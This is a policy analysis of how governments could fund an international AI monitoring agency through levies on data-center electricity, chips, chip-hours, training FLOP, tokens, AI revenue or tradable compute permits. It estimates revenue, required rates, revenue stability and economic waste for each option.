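A tax on chip-hours applies to the use of chips, not their purchase. Cloud companies already track usage by the hour, so they would add the tax to their customers' bills. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that pace, a 0.1 percent tax on Anthropic's spending would raise about $40 million a year, which is what the small agency would cost.

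Faivre and Cen warn that large companies could escape a tax on purchased compute by building their own data centers. Governments could tax internal use too, but only at a fixed amount per unit, because a company that uses its own chips pays no price that a percentage tax could apply to. A fixed tax per chip-hour would be the same for old and new chips, so it would fall most heavily on companies with older hardware, which need more hours to do the same work.

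FLOP avoid this problem and come closest to what AI regulators want to track. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the main training run, because measuring again after every later adjustment would be impractical. Developers could avoid some of a tax based on that count by moving work from the main run into later stages, which can also improve a model considerably.

Governments could tax only training runs above a compute threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 FLOP as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny and predicts that only a few companies will attempt frontier runs, once or twice a year each. The tax would fall on the intended companies, but there would be very few of them. If four companies each carried out two equal runs a year, canceling one run would remove an eighth of the revenue. Governments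 would also need to change the threshold often. *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run in two years would use 25 times as much compute as the largest today.

Counting operations is difficult, partly because computers store numbers in different formats. A chip can typically perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and developers use the shorter format where they can accept less precision. If a law taxes every operation equally, an 8-bit operation is taxed as much as a 16-bit one, though it needs about half the chip time. The law could instead weight operations by their number of bits. Epoch AI uses bit-operations to compare chips for a similar reason, but if they were taxed, a developer could halve the tax by switching from 16-bit to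 8-bit numbers and still train much the same model.

Published speeds for a single chip can differ widely even within one number format. Bornstein and Bedi give the H100 a maximum speed of 133.8 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives it up to 1.4 trillion per second per watt, or about 980 trillion at the chip's full 700 watts. Both figures are correct, but the lower one is for the chip's general-purpose circuits and the higher one is for its tensor cores, which handle the large multiplications in AI. A tax on rated speed could be about seven times as high under one reading of the law as under the other.

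Operators also count their own FLOP. They can estimate a run's total from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips' running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. A company whose chips reached 40 percent of their top speed could cut its tax by a quarter by reporting 30 percent. Monitors could check by rerunning samples of the work, but that is among the most demanding forms of monitoring in the cost estimates above. A FLOP tax therefore couldn't reliably help pay for the large agency's monitoring tools until those tools were in place.

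A proposal from a 2023 hackathon would have taxed training data to avoid counting operations. It multiplied the number of bytes of data by the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and taxed the result above an exempt amount. In one example, a rate that charged ChatGPT $1 billion would charge a model that detects skin cancer 73 cents. Training compute rises roughly with parameters multiplied by data, so this was close to a FLOP tax. The proposal suggested that an international organization might supervise the formula, but the revenue would have gone to social programs or AI safety research.

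### Taxing compute or taxing AI services

Electricity, chips and chip-hours are all inputs that companies use to produce AI. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would rather tax the services that people buy. They distinguish the stock of productive equipment, such as a data center's hardware, from the flow of services it provides, such as chatbot subscriptions. They argue that taxing compute would discourage investment, much like taxing steel during the industrial revolution, whereas a tax on consumer services could work like an ordinary sales tax.

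Whether a tax on final consumption applies depends on the buyer as well as the product. It would apply when a person pays for a chatbot at home, but not when a manufacturer buys the same tokens to design a product, because those tokens are an input. A chip-hour is a flow, like any other service, but it is also an input when a developer buys it to train a model.

Their advice changes if AI comes to dominate the economy. In the technical paper behind the article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe a first stage in which AI displaces workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In a possible second stage, AI systems would put much of their output into more data centers and power plants. A tax on human consumption would not cover that output, so taxes on compute would become much more important. They also note that a chipmaker with monopoly profits could pay tax on those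 profits without reducing production. A sales tax on chips is a crude way to tax such profits, because the chipmaker may pass it on to buyers.

Korinek and Lockwood are looking for taxes large enough to replace lost taxes on labor, which provide about three-quarters of federal revenue. Their objection is weaker against a levy of a few hundred million dollars. The bigger difficulty for a monitoring levy is that their preferred tax base excludes AI development, which they also advise exempting from compute taxes. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though Anthropic had no say in the analysis.

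### Tokens

A token tax follows the sale of AI services more closely than any input tax. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, makes a detailed case for one. The tax would be a percentage of what an AI company bills for tokens, so a 10 percent rate would add 10 cents to a $1 purchase. It would apply only to use by final consumers, and companies below a revenue threshold would be exempt.

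Governments could tax AI where people use it, even if the data center is abroad. Countries with no large data centers could then still collect an international levy and contribute to it, and companies would gain less by moving their chips to a low-tax country.

The other advantage they claim is that existing methods of overseeing compute make the tax enforceable. Cloud companies would act as independent bookkeepers and check the token counts of the AI companies that rent their machines. The checks would have three stages:

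1. The cloud company tries to verify the count from its own logs, without access to the inner workings of the model.
2. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount for the type of model, based on average use.
3. If there is still a dispute, the AI company has to open its process to outside auditors.

The claim about enforcement is too strong. Irwin and colleagues describe the first two stages as unsolved problems, so at present every audit would have to go to the third stage, which they consider hard to legislate because companies want to protect trade secrets. An AI company could split the same text into tokens in different ways, secretly use a cheaper model, or hide the tokens a model produces while it reasons. These tricks matter most if the tax is a fixed amount per token. A tax set as a percentage of the bill needs no token count, because auditors can check invoices, as they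 do for sales taxes. That version is simpler to enforce, but it is almost the same as a tax on revenue.

Irwin and colleagues also acknowledge that companies could avoid the tax by running open models on their own machines. To find these companies, they suggest an international chip register and monitoring built into the hardware. The tax would again depend on some of the tools it is supposed to fund.

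AI companies already count tokens to charge their largest customers, as Casar pointed out in an op-ed for The American Prospect. Defining a token in law would be harder, because the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the language and on the software that divides it up. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), questioned whether governments could identify a single token.

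Irwin and colleagues prefer tokens to FLOP as a measure of the work that AI takes over from people. If a developer learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, a FLOP tax falls by half while a token tax stays the same. That is a good reason to tax tokens if the goal is to replace lost taxes on wages. But monitors want to know how much computing goes into new models, and Faivre and Cen point out that a token tax misses training. A company could spend a year training a dangerous model and owe nothing until it began to sell access.

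Inference at least provides a large tax base. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI used around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer users, based on 2.5 billion prompts a day. They estimate that training the most advanced models takes close to the same amount. Inference is also a steadier base, because people use chatbots every day while training happens in bursts.

### AI company revenue

A tax on revenue would use a figure that accountants already measure and public companies have to publish. The AI company would pay the tax, although it may pass some of it on to customers through higher prices. A tax on profit would be less useful at the moment because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, according to Ramzanali, and so pay no federal corporate income tax. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested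 a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of models, with the proceeds to be redistributed.

According to Osmonbekov, Casar's bill would charge a company 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is higher, when unemployment is 5 percent or less. Using both bases makes it harder to escape the tax by selling services too cheaply. Suppose a customer pays $20 for a subscription but uses tokens that would cost $60 at list price. The company would owe the token tax of $1.20 rather than the revenue tax of 60 cents. The bill also counts certain transactions with affiliated companies as revenue, which should make it harder to hide sales inside a corporate group.

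A government could tax data centers' revenue instead of AI companies' revenue, as Wyden proposes. The white paper from Senate Finance Committee Democrats (2026) calls this a Data Center Public Investment excise tax. It would exempt data center assets built before 2024 for all but the largest companies and would apply to data centers in space, according to the news site Nextgov. Like a tax on cloud purchases, it needs a rule for companies that use their own data centers, since they don't bill themselves for that use.

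Revenue is a poor measure of AI development. A revenue tax would miss a powerful model that a lab trains and keeps for internal research, but it could fall heavily on a company that sells an older model to millions of people. AI revenue is also hard to separate from other revenue when a company adds AI features to an office program or search engine without charging extra for them.

### Tradable compute permits

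In a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, Joel Christoph proposed using tradable permits, modeled on carbon trading, to both charge for large training runs and limit them. A regulator would decide which training runs count as high-stakes and cap the compute available for them in each period. Developers would need permits for these runs. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so a developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same run.

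Suppose the regulator auctions 100 permits a year and each covers 10^25 FLOP at a multiplier of 1. Two developers both plan runs of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Evaluators give the more careful developer a multiplier of 0.8 and the less careful one 1.5, so they need 32 and 60 permits. A third company buys the remaining eight. If permits sell for $1 million each, the careful developer pays $32 million and the less careful one $60 million. The less careful developer would pay $20 million less for permits if it improved its safeguards enough to lower its multiplier to 1, so it would save money overall if the improvements cost less than that.

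The auction would raise $100 million, less than half the cost of the medium agency. Christoph would spend such revenue on audits, evaluation facilities and safety-related public goods in countries that lack them. This is closer to a monitoring levy than most of the tax proposals, but Christoph does not name an international body to receive the money.

The multipliers also loosen the cap. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, the same number of permits would allow 25 percent more computing. That may be a reasonable reward for safer work, but it would not suit a treaty that sets an absolute limit on training.

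Permit revenue is hard to predict. The European Union issued too many carbon permits at first, and their price crashed. If the price in the example fell to $200,000, the auction would raise only $20 million, though a minimum price could prevent this. Governments might also give permits away. Bornstein and Bedi note that many leading carbon markets do so to discourage companies from moving elsewhere. Free permits could still limit training, but they would raise no money for inspectors. Christoph acknowledges other problems, including developers splitting a large run into smaller ones to stay below the threshold.

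### Matching the base to the aim

Governments can use separate measures to raise revenue and to restrain the largest training runs. Faivre and Cen think different AI taxes can work side by side, and Irwin and colleagues are open to combining token and FLOP taxes. An electricity levy on sites with many AI chips looks like the best starting point for steady revenue, because it covers both training and inference and uses existing meters. Permits or direct limits in a treaty are better suited to restraining the largest runs, and inspectors' salaries should not depend on how many of those runs take place.

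| What to tax | Steady revenue | Restraint of the largest training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Data center electricity | Good; covers training and inference | Weak; the tax per operation falls as chips improve |
| AI chip sales | Uneven; depends on new purchases | Weak; the charge ignores how buyers use the chips |
| Chip-hours | Good, if internal use is taxable | Moderate; large runs pay more, but so does heavy inference |
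| Training FLOP above a threshold | Poor; few companies and few runs | Strong at a high rate, if monitors can verify the count |
| Tokens | Good while AI sales hold up | Very weak; misses training |
| AI company revenue | Good while AI sales hold up | Very weak; misses models kept for internal use |
| Auctioned compute permits | Uncertain; depends on the permit price | Strong, if the cap is tight and monitors can enforce it |

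## Setting the rate and estimating the revenue

A simple formula gives a levy's yearly revenue:

revenue = tax base × rate × share of the base covered and collected

The base of an electricity levy is the number of megawatt-hours that data centers use in a year. The levy misses some of that use when countries stay out, the law exempts some sites or companies fail to pay. Suppose the participating countries account for 70 percent of the world's data center electricity, sites large enough to owe the tax use 80 percent of that, and governments collect 95 percent of what is due. The levy is then paid on 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 53 percent, of the world's use. If data centers worldwide use 500 terawatt-hours a year, a levy of $2 per megawatt-hour would raise $532 million, compared with $1 billion if it were paid on all of that use.

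The estimates below are based on current use and don't account for how companies would react to the tax. This omission should matter little at a few dollars per megawatt-hour, but it would overstate the revenue from a high rate. The revenue totals and break-even rates are this report's own calculations from published figures.

### What an electricity levy would raise

Data centers used about 415 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. A levy of $1 per megawatt-hour on all of it would have raised about $415 million. At $11, the rate of Virginia's new tax, it would have raised about $4.6 billion.

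The International Energy Agency (IEA), a separate body from the IAEA, has published newer figures in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. It reports that electricity use grew 17 percent to 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and should reach 950 by 2030. Although companies are investing far more, the 2030 forecast has hardly changed in a year because shortages of memory chips, grid connections and power equipment limit how fast they can build. Evans (2026), in the Carbon Brief article *IEA*, reports that the main scenarios in the agency's November 2026 energy outlook also changed little from the year before.

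AI's share of data center electricity use can be estimated from growth forecasts. The IEA expects use at AI-focused data centers to triple between 2025 and 2030, and *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf 2026), a presentation for the agency, puts growth at conventional ones at 40 percent. If total use rises from 485 terawatt-hours to 950 over that period, and AI-focused sites used A terawatt-hours in 2025, then 3A + 1.4 × (485 − A) = 950, and A is about 169. This estimate is sensitive to rounding in the forecasts. If AI-focused use grows 3.2-fold, A falls to about 150.

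An earlier projection supports the lower number. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects that electricity use by servers with AI chips will grow 30 percent a year from 2024 to 2030, or 4.8-fold. The agency says AI-focused use grew 50 percent in 2025, which would leave about 3.2-fold growth by 2030. The estimates here therefore use 150 terawatt-hours, or 31 percent of the total. This is a rough measure of AI's electricity use, since some AI runs in ordinary data centers and AI-focused sites do some other work.

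Many versions of the levy would begin with only the United States and China. NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA* gives their shares of global data center electricity use in 2024 as 45 and 25 percent. If the shares were the same in 2025, the two countries used about 340 terawatt-hours that year. Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption* attributes 80 percent of the projected growth to them, which would raise their combined share to about 76 percent by 2030.

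| Base | Terawatt-hours | Revenue at $1 per MWh | Revenue at $11 per MWh | At $11, with a third of the base escaping |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All data centers, 2024 | 415 | $415 million | $4.6 billion | $3.0 billion |
| All data centers, 2025 | 485 | $485 million | $5.3 billion | $3.6 billion |
| United States and China, 2025 | 340 | $340 million | $3.7 billion | $2.5 billion |
| AI-focused data centers, 2025 | 150 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $1.1 billion |
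| All data centers, 2030 (projected) | 950 | $950 million | $10.5 billion | $7.0 billion |

A levy on AI-focused sites alone would depend heavily on US participation. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the United States hosted around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. If its share of AI electricity is similar, then without the United States this levy would cover less than 40 terawatt-hours and raise about $410 million at Virginia's rate. A levy on all data centers outside the United States would raise about $2.9 billion.

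The loss of a third is an assumption. One likely source of losses is data centers that now generate their own power from natural gas, which a tax only on electricity delivered by utilities would miss. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such generators by 2030 and says that reliable supply takes 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the site's demand. If the sites draw power constantly, the generators could supply roughly 77 to 182 terawatt-hours a year, or 8 to 19 percent of the projected total. The levy should therefore apply to all electricity used, whatever its source.

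The number of people who use chatbots has little effect on the tax base. The IEA estimates that if AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. A tax of $11 per megawatt-hour would raise less than $44 million from them. Most of the growth in the base has to come from heavier uses such as video, long reasoning and agents that carry out tasks in many steps, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a text query. The energy needed for a given task has also been falling at least tenfold a year. Small errors in forecasting either trend could make a large difference to revenue in 2030, so a legislature shouldn't commit the projected $10.5 billion in advance.

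### Capital spending and chip-hours

Governments could also tax capital spending, which is what companies spend on long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on compute clusters that year, and they put worldwide spending at almost $1 trillion. A 0.1 percent levy would raise about $670 million from those American companies, or nearly $1 billion if every country took part.

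The American figure has risen since. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the October forecasts of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026. At the midpoint, a 0.1 percent tax would raise $730 million, or $487 million if a third of the spending escaped the tax. Amazon would pay about 30 percent of the total. Not all of the capital spending goes to data centers, let alone AI, so the law would have to define which spending is taxed. It would also have to cover companies that build data centers and lease them out, or the four companies could avoid much of the tax by renting.

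Planning a chip-hour levy requires an estimate of how many AI chips are running, which can be derived from electricity use. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Stargate Abilene, an OpenAI data center in Texas, runs an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. If AI-focused data centers used all their 150 terawatt-hours on such chips, they would run 75 billion chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 8.6 million chips in constant use. Many installed chips are older and draw less power. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the totals would be 107 billion chip-hours and 12 million chips. The count would be higher still if chips spent some hours at partial power.

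One cent per chip-hour would then raise between $750 million and $1.07 billion, or $500 million to $710 million if a third of chip-hours went untaxed. The tax would add little to the price of a chip-hour. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's current chips earns nearly $200 million a month, or about $5.50 per chip-hour. The half a cent per GPU-hour that Valenti suggests would raise roughly $375 million to $535 million before exemptions for smaller sites.

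### The rate each agency would need

Dividing each agency's cost by the base gives the lowest rate that pays for it. The table assumes that governments collect everything due.

| Base | Small agency, $40 million | Medium agency, $220 million | Large agency, $2 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Electricity, all data centers (per MWh) | $0.08 | $0.45 | $4.12 |
| Electricity, United States and China (per MWh) | $0.12 | $0.65 | $5.88 |
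| Electricity, AI-focused data centers (per MWh) | $0.27 | $1.47 | $13.33 |
| Capital spending of the four companies | 0.0055% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Chip-hours, assuming 75 billion a year | 0.05 cents | 0.29 cents | 2.7 cents |

If a third of the tax base escapes the tax, every rate in the table must rise by half to raise the same revenue. The medium agency would then need $2.20 per megawatt-hour from AI-focused sites, and the large agency would need $20. Even then, Virginia's rate would pay for the large agency if it were charged to all data centers, or just to those in the United States and China. It would not raise enough if it were charged only to AI-focused sites.

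In the hardest case, only the United States adopts the levy, it covers only AI-focused sites, and it loses a third of its base, leaving about 75 terawatt-hours to tax. The medium agency would then need a levy of $2.93 per megawatt-hour, still just below Valenti's range of $3 to $4, and the large agency would need one of almost $27.

A break-even rate leaves nothing to save for a bad year, so governments should start with a higher one. If a third of the electricity used by AI-focused sites worldwide escaped the levy, a rate of $3 per megawatt-hour on the remaining 100 terawatt-hours would raise $300 million a year. The medium agency could save $80 million of that each year.

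The rate should be a fixed sum per megawatt-hour, not a percentage of the electricity bill. The Hormuz crisis of 2026 caused what the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history, and under a percentage tax, the monitors' budget would jump with power prices in every such shock. The law should index the fixed sum to inflation. Otherwise, at 3 percent inflation a year, $3 would buy in five years what $2.59 buys today.

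### How steady the money would be

Faivre and Cen describe an AI tax as "a steady source of revenue" for oversight. How steady that revenue would be depends mainly on whether the tax falls on building data centers or running them.

Capital spending is volatile even when it is growing. The IEA says that the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects them to spend 75 percent more in 2026. Revenue from a 0.1 percent levy would therefore rise from about $400 million to $700 million in one year, an increase larger than the medium agency's whole budget. A single company can also move the total. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion between July and October because outside suppliers delivered late.

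Spending could fall just as quickly. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Lower share prices don't reduce the levy by themselves, but companies can no longer pay for all their data center investment from their own funds, and the IEA warns that the pace of building is now sensitive to market sentiment and financing. The October forecasts came before the worst of the fall in shares, so they are a poor guide to how companies will respond.

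If a slump cut capital spending in half, a spending levy that had raised $300 million would raise $150 million, leaving the medium agency $70 million short. An electricity levy would probably lose much less. Operators have already paid for their chips, so it makes sense to keep running them as long as customers pay more than the cost of power and upkeep. If an operator goes bankrupt, a buyer can keep the site running and take over the tax. Some new sites would keep opening for a while, since an American data center takes about two years from approval to operation. Companies could still abandon unfinished projects, because the chips, the most expensive part, usually arrive last.

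At the $3 rate, the electricity levy could lose more than a quarter of its base before revenue fell below the medium agency's budget. If operators switched off a fifth of their AI capacity, revenue would drop from $300 million to $240 million.

A treaty that limits AI development threatens the levy more than a slump does. Nobody publishes a reliable split of AI electricity between training and inference. A rough guess is that training uses half, based on Bornstein and Bedi's estimate that OpenAI uses similar amounts of compute for each. If governments stopped all training and the chips stood idle, the levy on AI-focused sites would apply to 50 terawatt-hours instead of 100. At $3, it would raise $150 million. A treaty that strict would probably need something like the large agency, which would require a rate of $40.

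A levy on all data centers would lose a far smaller share of its revenue after the treaty. If a third of the electricity use escaped the levy, it would collect on 323 terawatt-hours before the treaty and 273 afterwards, a fall of 15 percent. The large agency would then need a rate of about $7.30 per megawatt-hour. If the levy is meant to keep raising enough money after the treaty succeeds, this is a strong reason to accept some unfairness to companies that store records or stream video.

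The treaty might also recover part of the loss. Inspectors would know where most AI chips were, so fewer sites could avoid the tax. If the share of electricity escaping the tax fell from a third to 5 percent, the AI-focused levy would apply to 71 terawatt-hours after the halt instead of 50. Companies might use idle training chips for inference, but only if they could find enough customers.

A capital spending levy would do worst under a treaty. Governments that stop large training runs may well restrict new chips too, and companies would have less reason to buy them anyway. Revenue from the four companies might then depend on what they spent on repairs, replacements and construction for other purposes.

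Auctioned compute permits can raise more revenue even when governments issue fewer of them, because scarcity raises their price. If governments reduced the supply from 100 permits to 60 and the price doubled from $1 million to $2 million, revenue would rise from $100 million to $120 million. By contrast, revenue from a tax at a fixed rate falls at the same rate as the activity it covers. Emissions under the European trading system have fallen by roughly 47 percent, according to the World Economic Forum article on carbon markets, so a constant charge on each ton would now raise little more than half of what it did at the start. But permit prices can also collapse. The Adaptation Fund, an international climate fund, lost much of its income when the price of carbon credits collapsed.

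### Reserves, caps and adjustable rates

An agency can't hire inspectors when revenue is high and dismiss them when it falls, because new inspectors need training and the best would not come back. A reserve would let it keep them. In the $3 example, the medium agency saves $80 million a year, which adds up to a full year's budget of $220 million in just under three years. If the treaty then cuts revenue to $150 million, the reserve covers the $70 million annual gap for about three years. The same reserve would be much less useful to the large agency, which spends $220 million in under six weeks.

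Saving revenue works only if the levy starts before the limits take effect. A founding gift could cover the gap. The $1 billion that cknoll wants from Anthropic would probably do more good as a reserve than as an operating budget.

The levy could also raise too much money. If AI-focused electricity use triples by 2030, a $3 levy would raise $900 million a year even if a third of that use went untaxed. That is more than four times what the medium agency costs, and companies would reasonably complain that they were paying for something other than inspections. The agency's income would also rise with the activity it monitors, which is awkward for a body that may have to recommend limits on that activity. A revenue cap would address both problems. The law could, for example, let the agency keep its approved budget plus 20 percent until the reserve is full, and use anything above that to reduce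 the next year's tax.

Governments could go further and let the rate adjust every year by formula:

rate = (approved budget + payment into the reserve) ÷ megawatt-hours on which governments collected tax last year

Excluding the reserve, the medium agency would need a tax of $2.20 per megawatt-hour if governments collect it on 100 terawatt-hours, 73 cents if they collect it on 300, and $4.40 if a treaty has reduced the base to 50. Revenue would depend on the agency's costs rather than on how well AI companies do.

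Because the formula uses the previous year's figures, the rate would adjust late if the tax base fell suddenly. If the base halved, the agency would lose half of one year's budget before the rate caught up. The reserve would therefore need to be at least $110 million for the medium agency and $1 billion for the large one.

An adjustable rate can also keep rising, because each increase gives companies more reason to leave or cheat, which shrinks the base and pushes the rate up again. A ceiling would stop this but limit what the levy can pay for. With a ceiling of $10 per megawatt-hour, governments would have to collect the levy on at least 200 terawatt-hours a year to fund the large agency. AI-focused sites could provide 300 by 2030 even if a third of their electricity use escaped the levy, but a halt to training that halved that amount would leave the agency $500 million short each year.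 Governments could agree from the start to extend the levy to all large data centers if the rate reaches its ceiling.

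## Weighing the economic cost of the levy

Many economists oppose taxing compute, whatever governments do with the money. Companies mostly buy compute to make something else, and there is a well-known argument against taxing such inputs. The argument is much weaker at the low rates that would pay for inspectors than at the rates that would slow AI down or replace taxes on wages.

### The production efficiency result

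In *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971), the economists Diamond and Mirrlees studied a government that needs revenue but cannot charge each person a fixed sum suited to their circumstances. It can tax any sale between producers and consumers at any rate, which makes the price the buyer pays differ from the price the seller receives. The government chooses the taxes that leave people best off, given what the economy can produce.

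Diamond and Mirrlees proved that under the best taxes the economy produces efficiently, meaning it cannot make more of one good without making less of another. In their model, people's welfare depends only on the prices they face. If production were inefficient, the government could lower the price of something people buy, and producers could meet the extra demand by removing the inefficiency. People would gain, so the original taxes were not the best.

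Taxes on intermediate goods, which firms use to make other goods, waste resources by pushing firms toward less efficient methods. Suppose a drug company can screen a batch of molecules with AI for $100 or in a laboratory for $104. A 5 percent tax on the AI raises its price to $105, so the company switches to the laboratory. Each batch now takes $4 more of labor and equipment, and the government collects nothing. If the government had taxed the finished drug instead, the company would have kept using AI.

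Diamond and Mirrlees explain the result similarly. When firms earn no profits, a tax on their inputs raises the price of final goods. The government could raise the same money by taxing final sales, without increasing those prices more than the input tax does or changing how firms produce. *Optimal Intermediate Good Taxation* (Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in a simpler model, in which one industry makes an input from labor and another turns it into a consumer good.

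Several of the theorem's assumptions fit AI badly. It assumes that firms face competition and constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles output and no firm earns a profit. Diamond and Mirrlees call this assumption critical. But companies that produce compute may earn monopoly profits, as Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recognize in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*.

The government also has to set all its other taxes at their best levels, which the United States does not do. According to Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* (2026), the tax code subsidizes corporate borrowing for AI data centers. A small levy on those data centers could cancel part of that subsidy and so make investment less distorted.

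Finally, the theorem concerns a single government that can tax every final sale. Diamond and Mirrlees discuss foreign trade only briefly and don't cover cases where governments react strategically to each other. No international body can put a sales tax on the world's chatbot users. But this helps the case for a levy only a little, because each government could pay its dues to such a body from its own sales tax.

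More recent theory qualifies the result. In *Generalized Production Efficiency*, Jacquet and Lehmann allow for imperfect competition and less-than-ideal taxes. They find that efficient production is the right goal only if the tax system can compensate people when wages and other incomes shift, which requires it to target each kind of income separately. They name AI and robotics among the developments that call the original theorem into question.

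The theorem is still a good reason to prefer other taxes when a government needs a lot of money. But it only ranks taxes and does not show how much a government loses by choosing the worse one.

### The critics' case against a compute tax

Albrecht, the chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, applied the theorem to compute in June 2026. AI chips help companies discover drugs, forecast the weather and detect fraud, so a compute tax would raise the cost of all three. Albrecht adds that data centers are capital. Another standard result, Chamley-Judd, is a reason not to tax capital, because such taxes discourage investment, in this case the investment that makes AI cheaper. The Cato Institute (2026) cites Albrecht and makes the same point about chips, power generation and data centers.

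Albrecht also warns that such taxes compound, as when a 10 percent tariff on car parts becomes a 30 percent effective tax on the finished car. This comparison doesn't fit a levy that governments collect once, at the data center's meter. Suppose compute makes up half of an AI company's costs, and AI services make up 4 percent of a drug company's costs. If compute becomes 1 percent more expensive, the drug company's costs rise by 0.02 percent. Percentage markups along the way would make this increase slightly larger, but it would not triple as in the tariff example.

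*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, published the same month by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, raises four objections. Two concern whether AI will cause mass unemployment or shrink the tax base. They don't apply to a levy that funds inspectors, because the case for that levy doesn't depend on either happening. The third is that investment would move abroad. Whether it would depends on how governments collect the levy and how many take part.

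The remaining objection is that a tax would slow productivity growth. The Congressional Budget Office expects productivity to grow by an average of 1.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with more than 3 percent in many years of the 1960s. ITIF expects higher costs to discourage smaller firms most. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to South Korea, where ITIF wants AI to spread beyond a few large companies.

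*A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, objects to treating computing like tobacco. It compares a tax meant to slow AI with the several dollars that many states and cities charge on a pack of cigarettes. The comparison is fair for a tax meant to change behavior, but less apt for a monitoring levy, which would be much smaller. At a rate of half a percent, the tax on a $10 pack would be 5 cents.

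### How waste grows with the rate (original calculations)

Economists measure the waste from a tax by the purchases it prevents. Suppose a chip-hour costs $3.00 to provide and a tax raises its price to $3.10. A customer who values the hour at $3.04 no longer buys it, so they lose 4 cents of benefit and the government collects nothing. Customers who still buy the hour pay 10 cents more, but that money goes to the inspectors and is not waste.

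A simple formula approximates the total. Let *S* be spending on compute before the tax and *t* the tax as a share of the price. Let *e* be the responsiveness of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The tax then prevents purchases worth *e* × *t* × *S*. Customers valued some of these at barely more than their cost and others at almost the full taxed price, so the average loss is half the tax, or *t*/2 for each dollar of lost purchases. This gives:

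waste = ½ × *e* × *t*² × *S*

Revenue is roughly *t* × *S*, so the waste per dollar raised is about ½ × *e* × *t*. Doubling the rate doubles the waste per dollar and quadruples the total waste. The table assumes $100 billion of spending, a responsiveness of 1 and purchases that fall in a straight line as the price rises.

| Tax rate | Revenue | Waste | Waste per dollar raised |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
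| 1% | $0.99 billion | $5 million | 0.5 cents |
| 10% | $9 billion | $500 million | 5.6 cents |
| 50% | $25 billion | $12.5 billion | 50 cents |

The 50 percent tax raises about 25 times as much as the 1 percent tax and wastes 2,500 times as much. Albrecht also says that waste grows with the square of the rate, and uses this to argue against funding a basic income from a base as narrow as compute. The same formula implies that a levy with a very low rate would cause little waste.

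The straight-line assumption is crude at high tax rates. If buyers instead spent the same total amount, including the tax, the 50 percent tax would waste about 22 cents per dollar. The responsiveness of 1 is also a guess. If it were 3, perhaps because companies could easily move their computing elsewhere, the 1 percent tax would waste about 1.5 cents per dollar.

### What the levy adds to a chip-hour

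Virginia's rate of $11 per megawatt-hour is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, would owe 1.54 cents per hour of use. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), rentals in mid-October averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

Newer chips, at about 2 kilowatts each, would owe 2.2 cents. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median posted price of $5.45 an hour in November for the newest group of chips, which includes a cheaper gaming card. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives $9.52 for Nvidia's B200.

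| Chip and price measure | Price per hour | Levy per hour | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100, transactions | $2.74 | 1.54 cents | 0.56% |
| H100, advertised | $3.53 | 1.54 cents | 0.44% |
| Newest chips, posted | $5.45 | 2.2 cents | 0.40% |
| B200, implied | $9.52 | 2.2 cents | 0.23% |

The price of a B200 rose 4.7 percent in one week of November, about 20 times as much as the levy would add.

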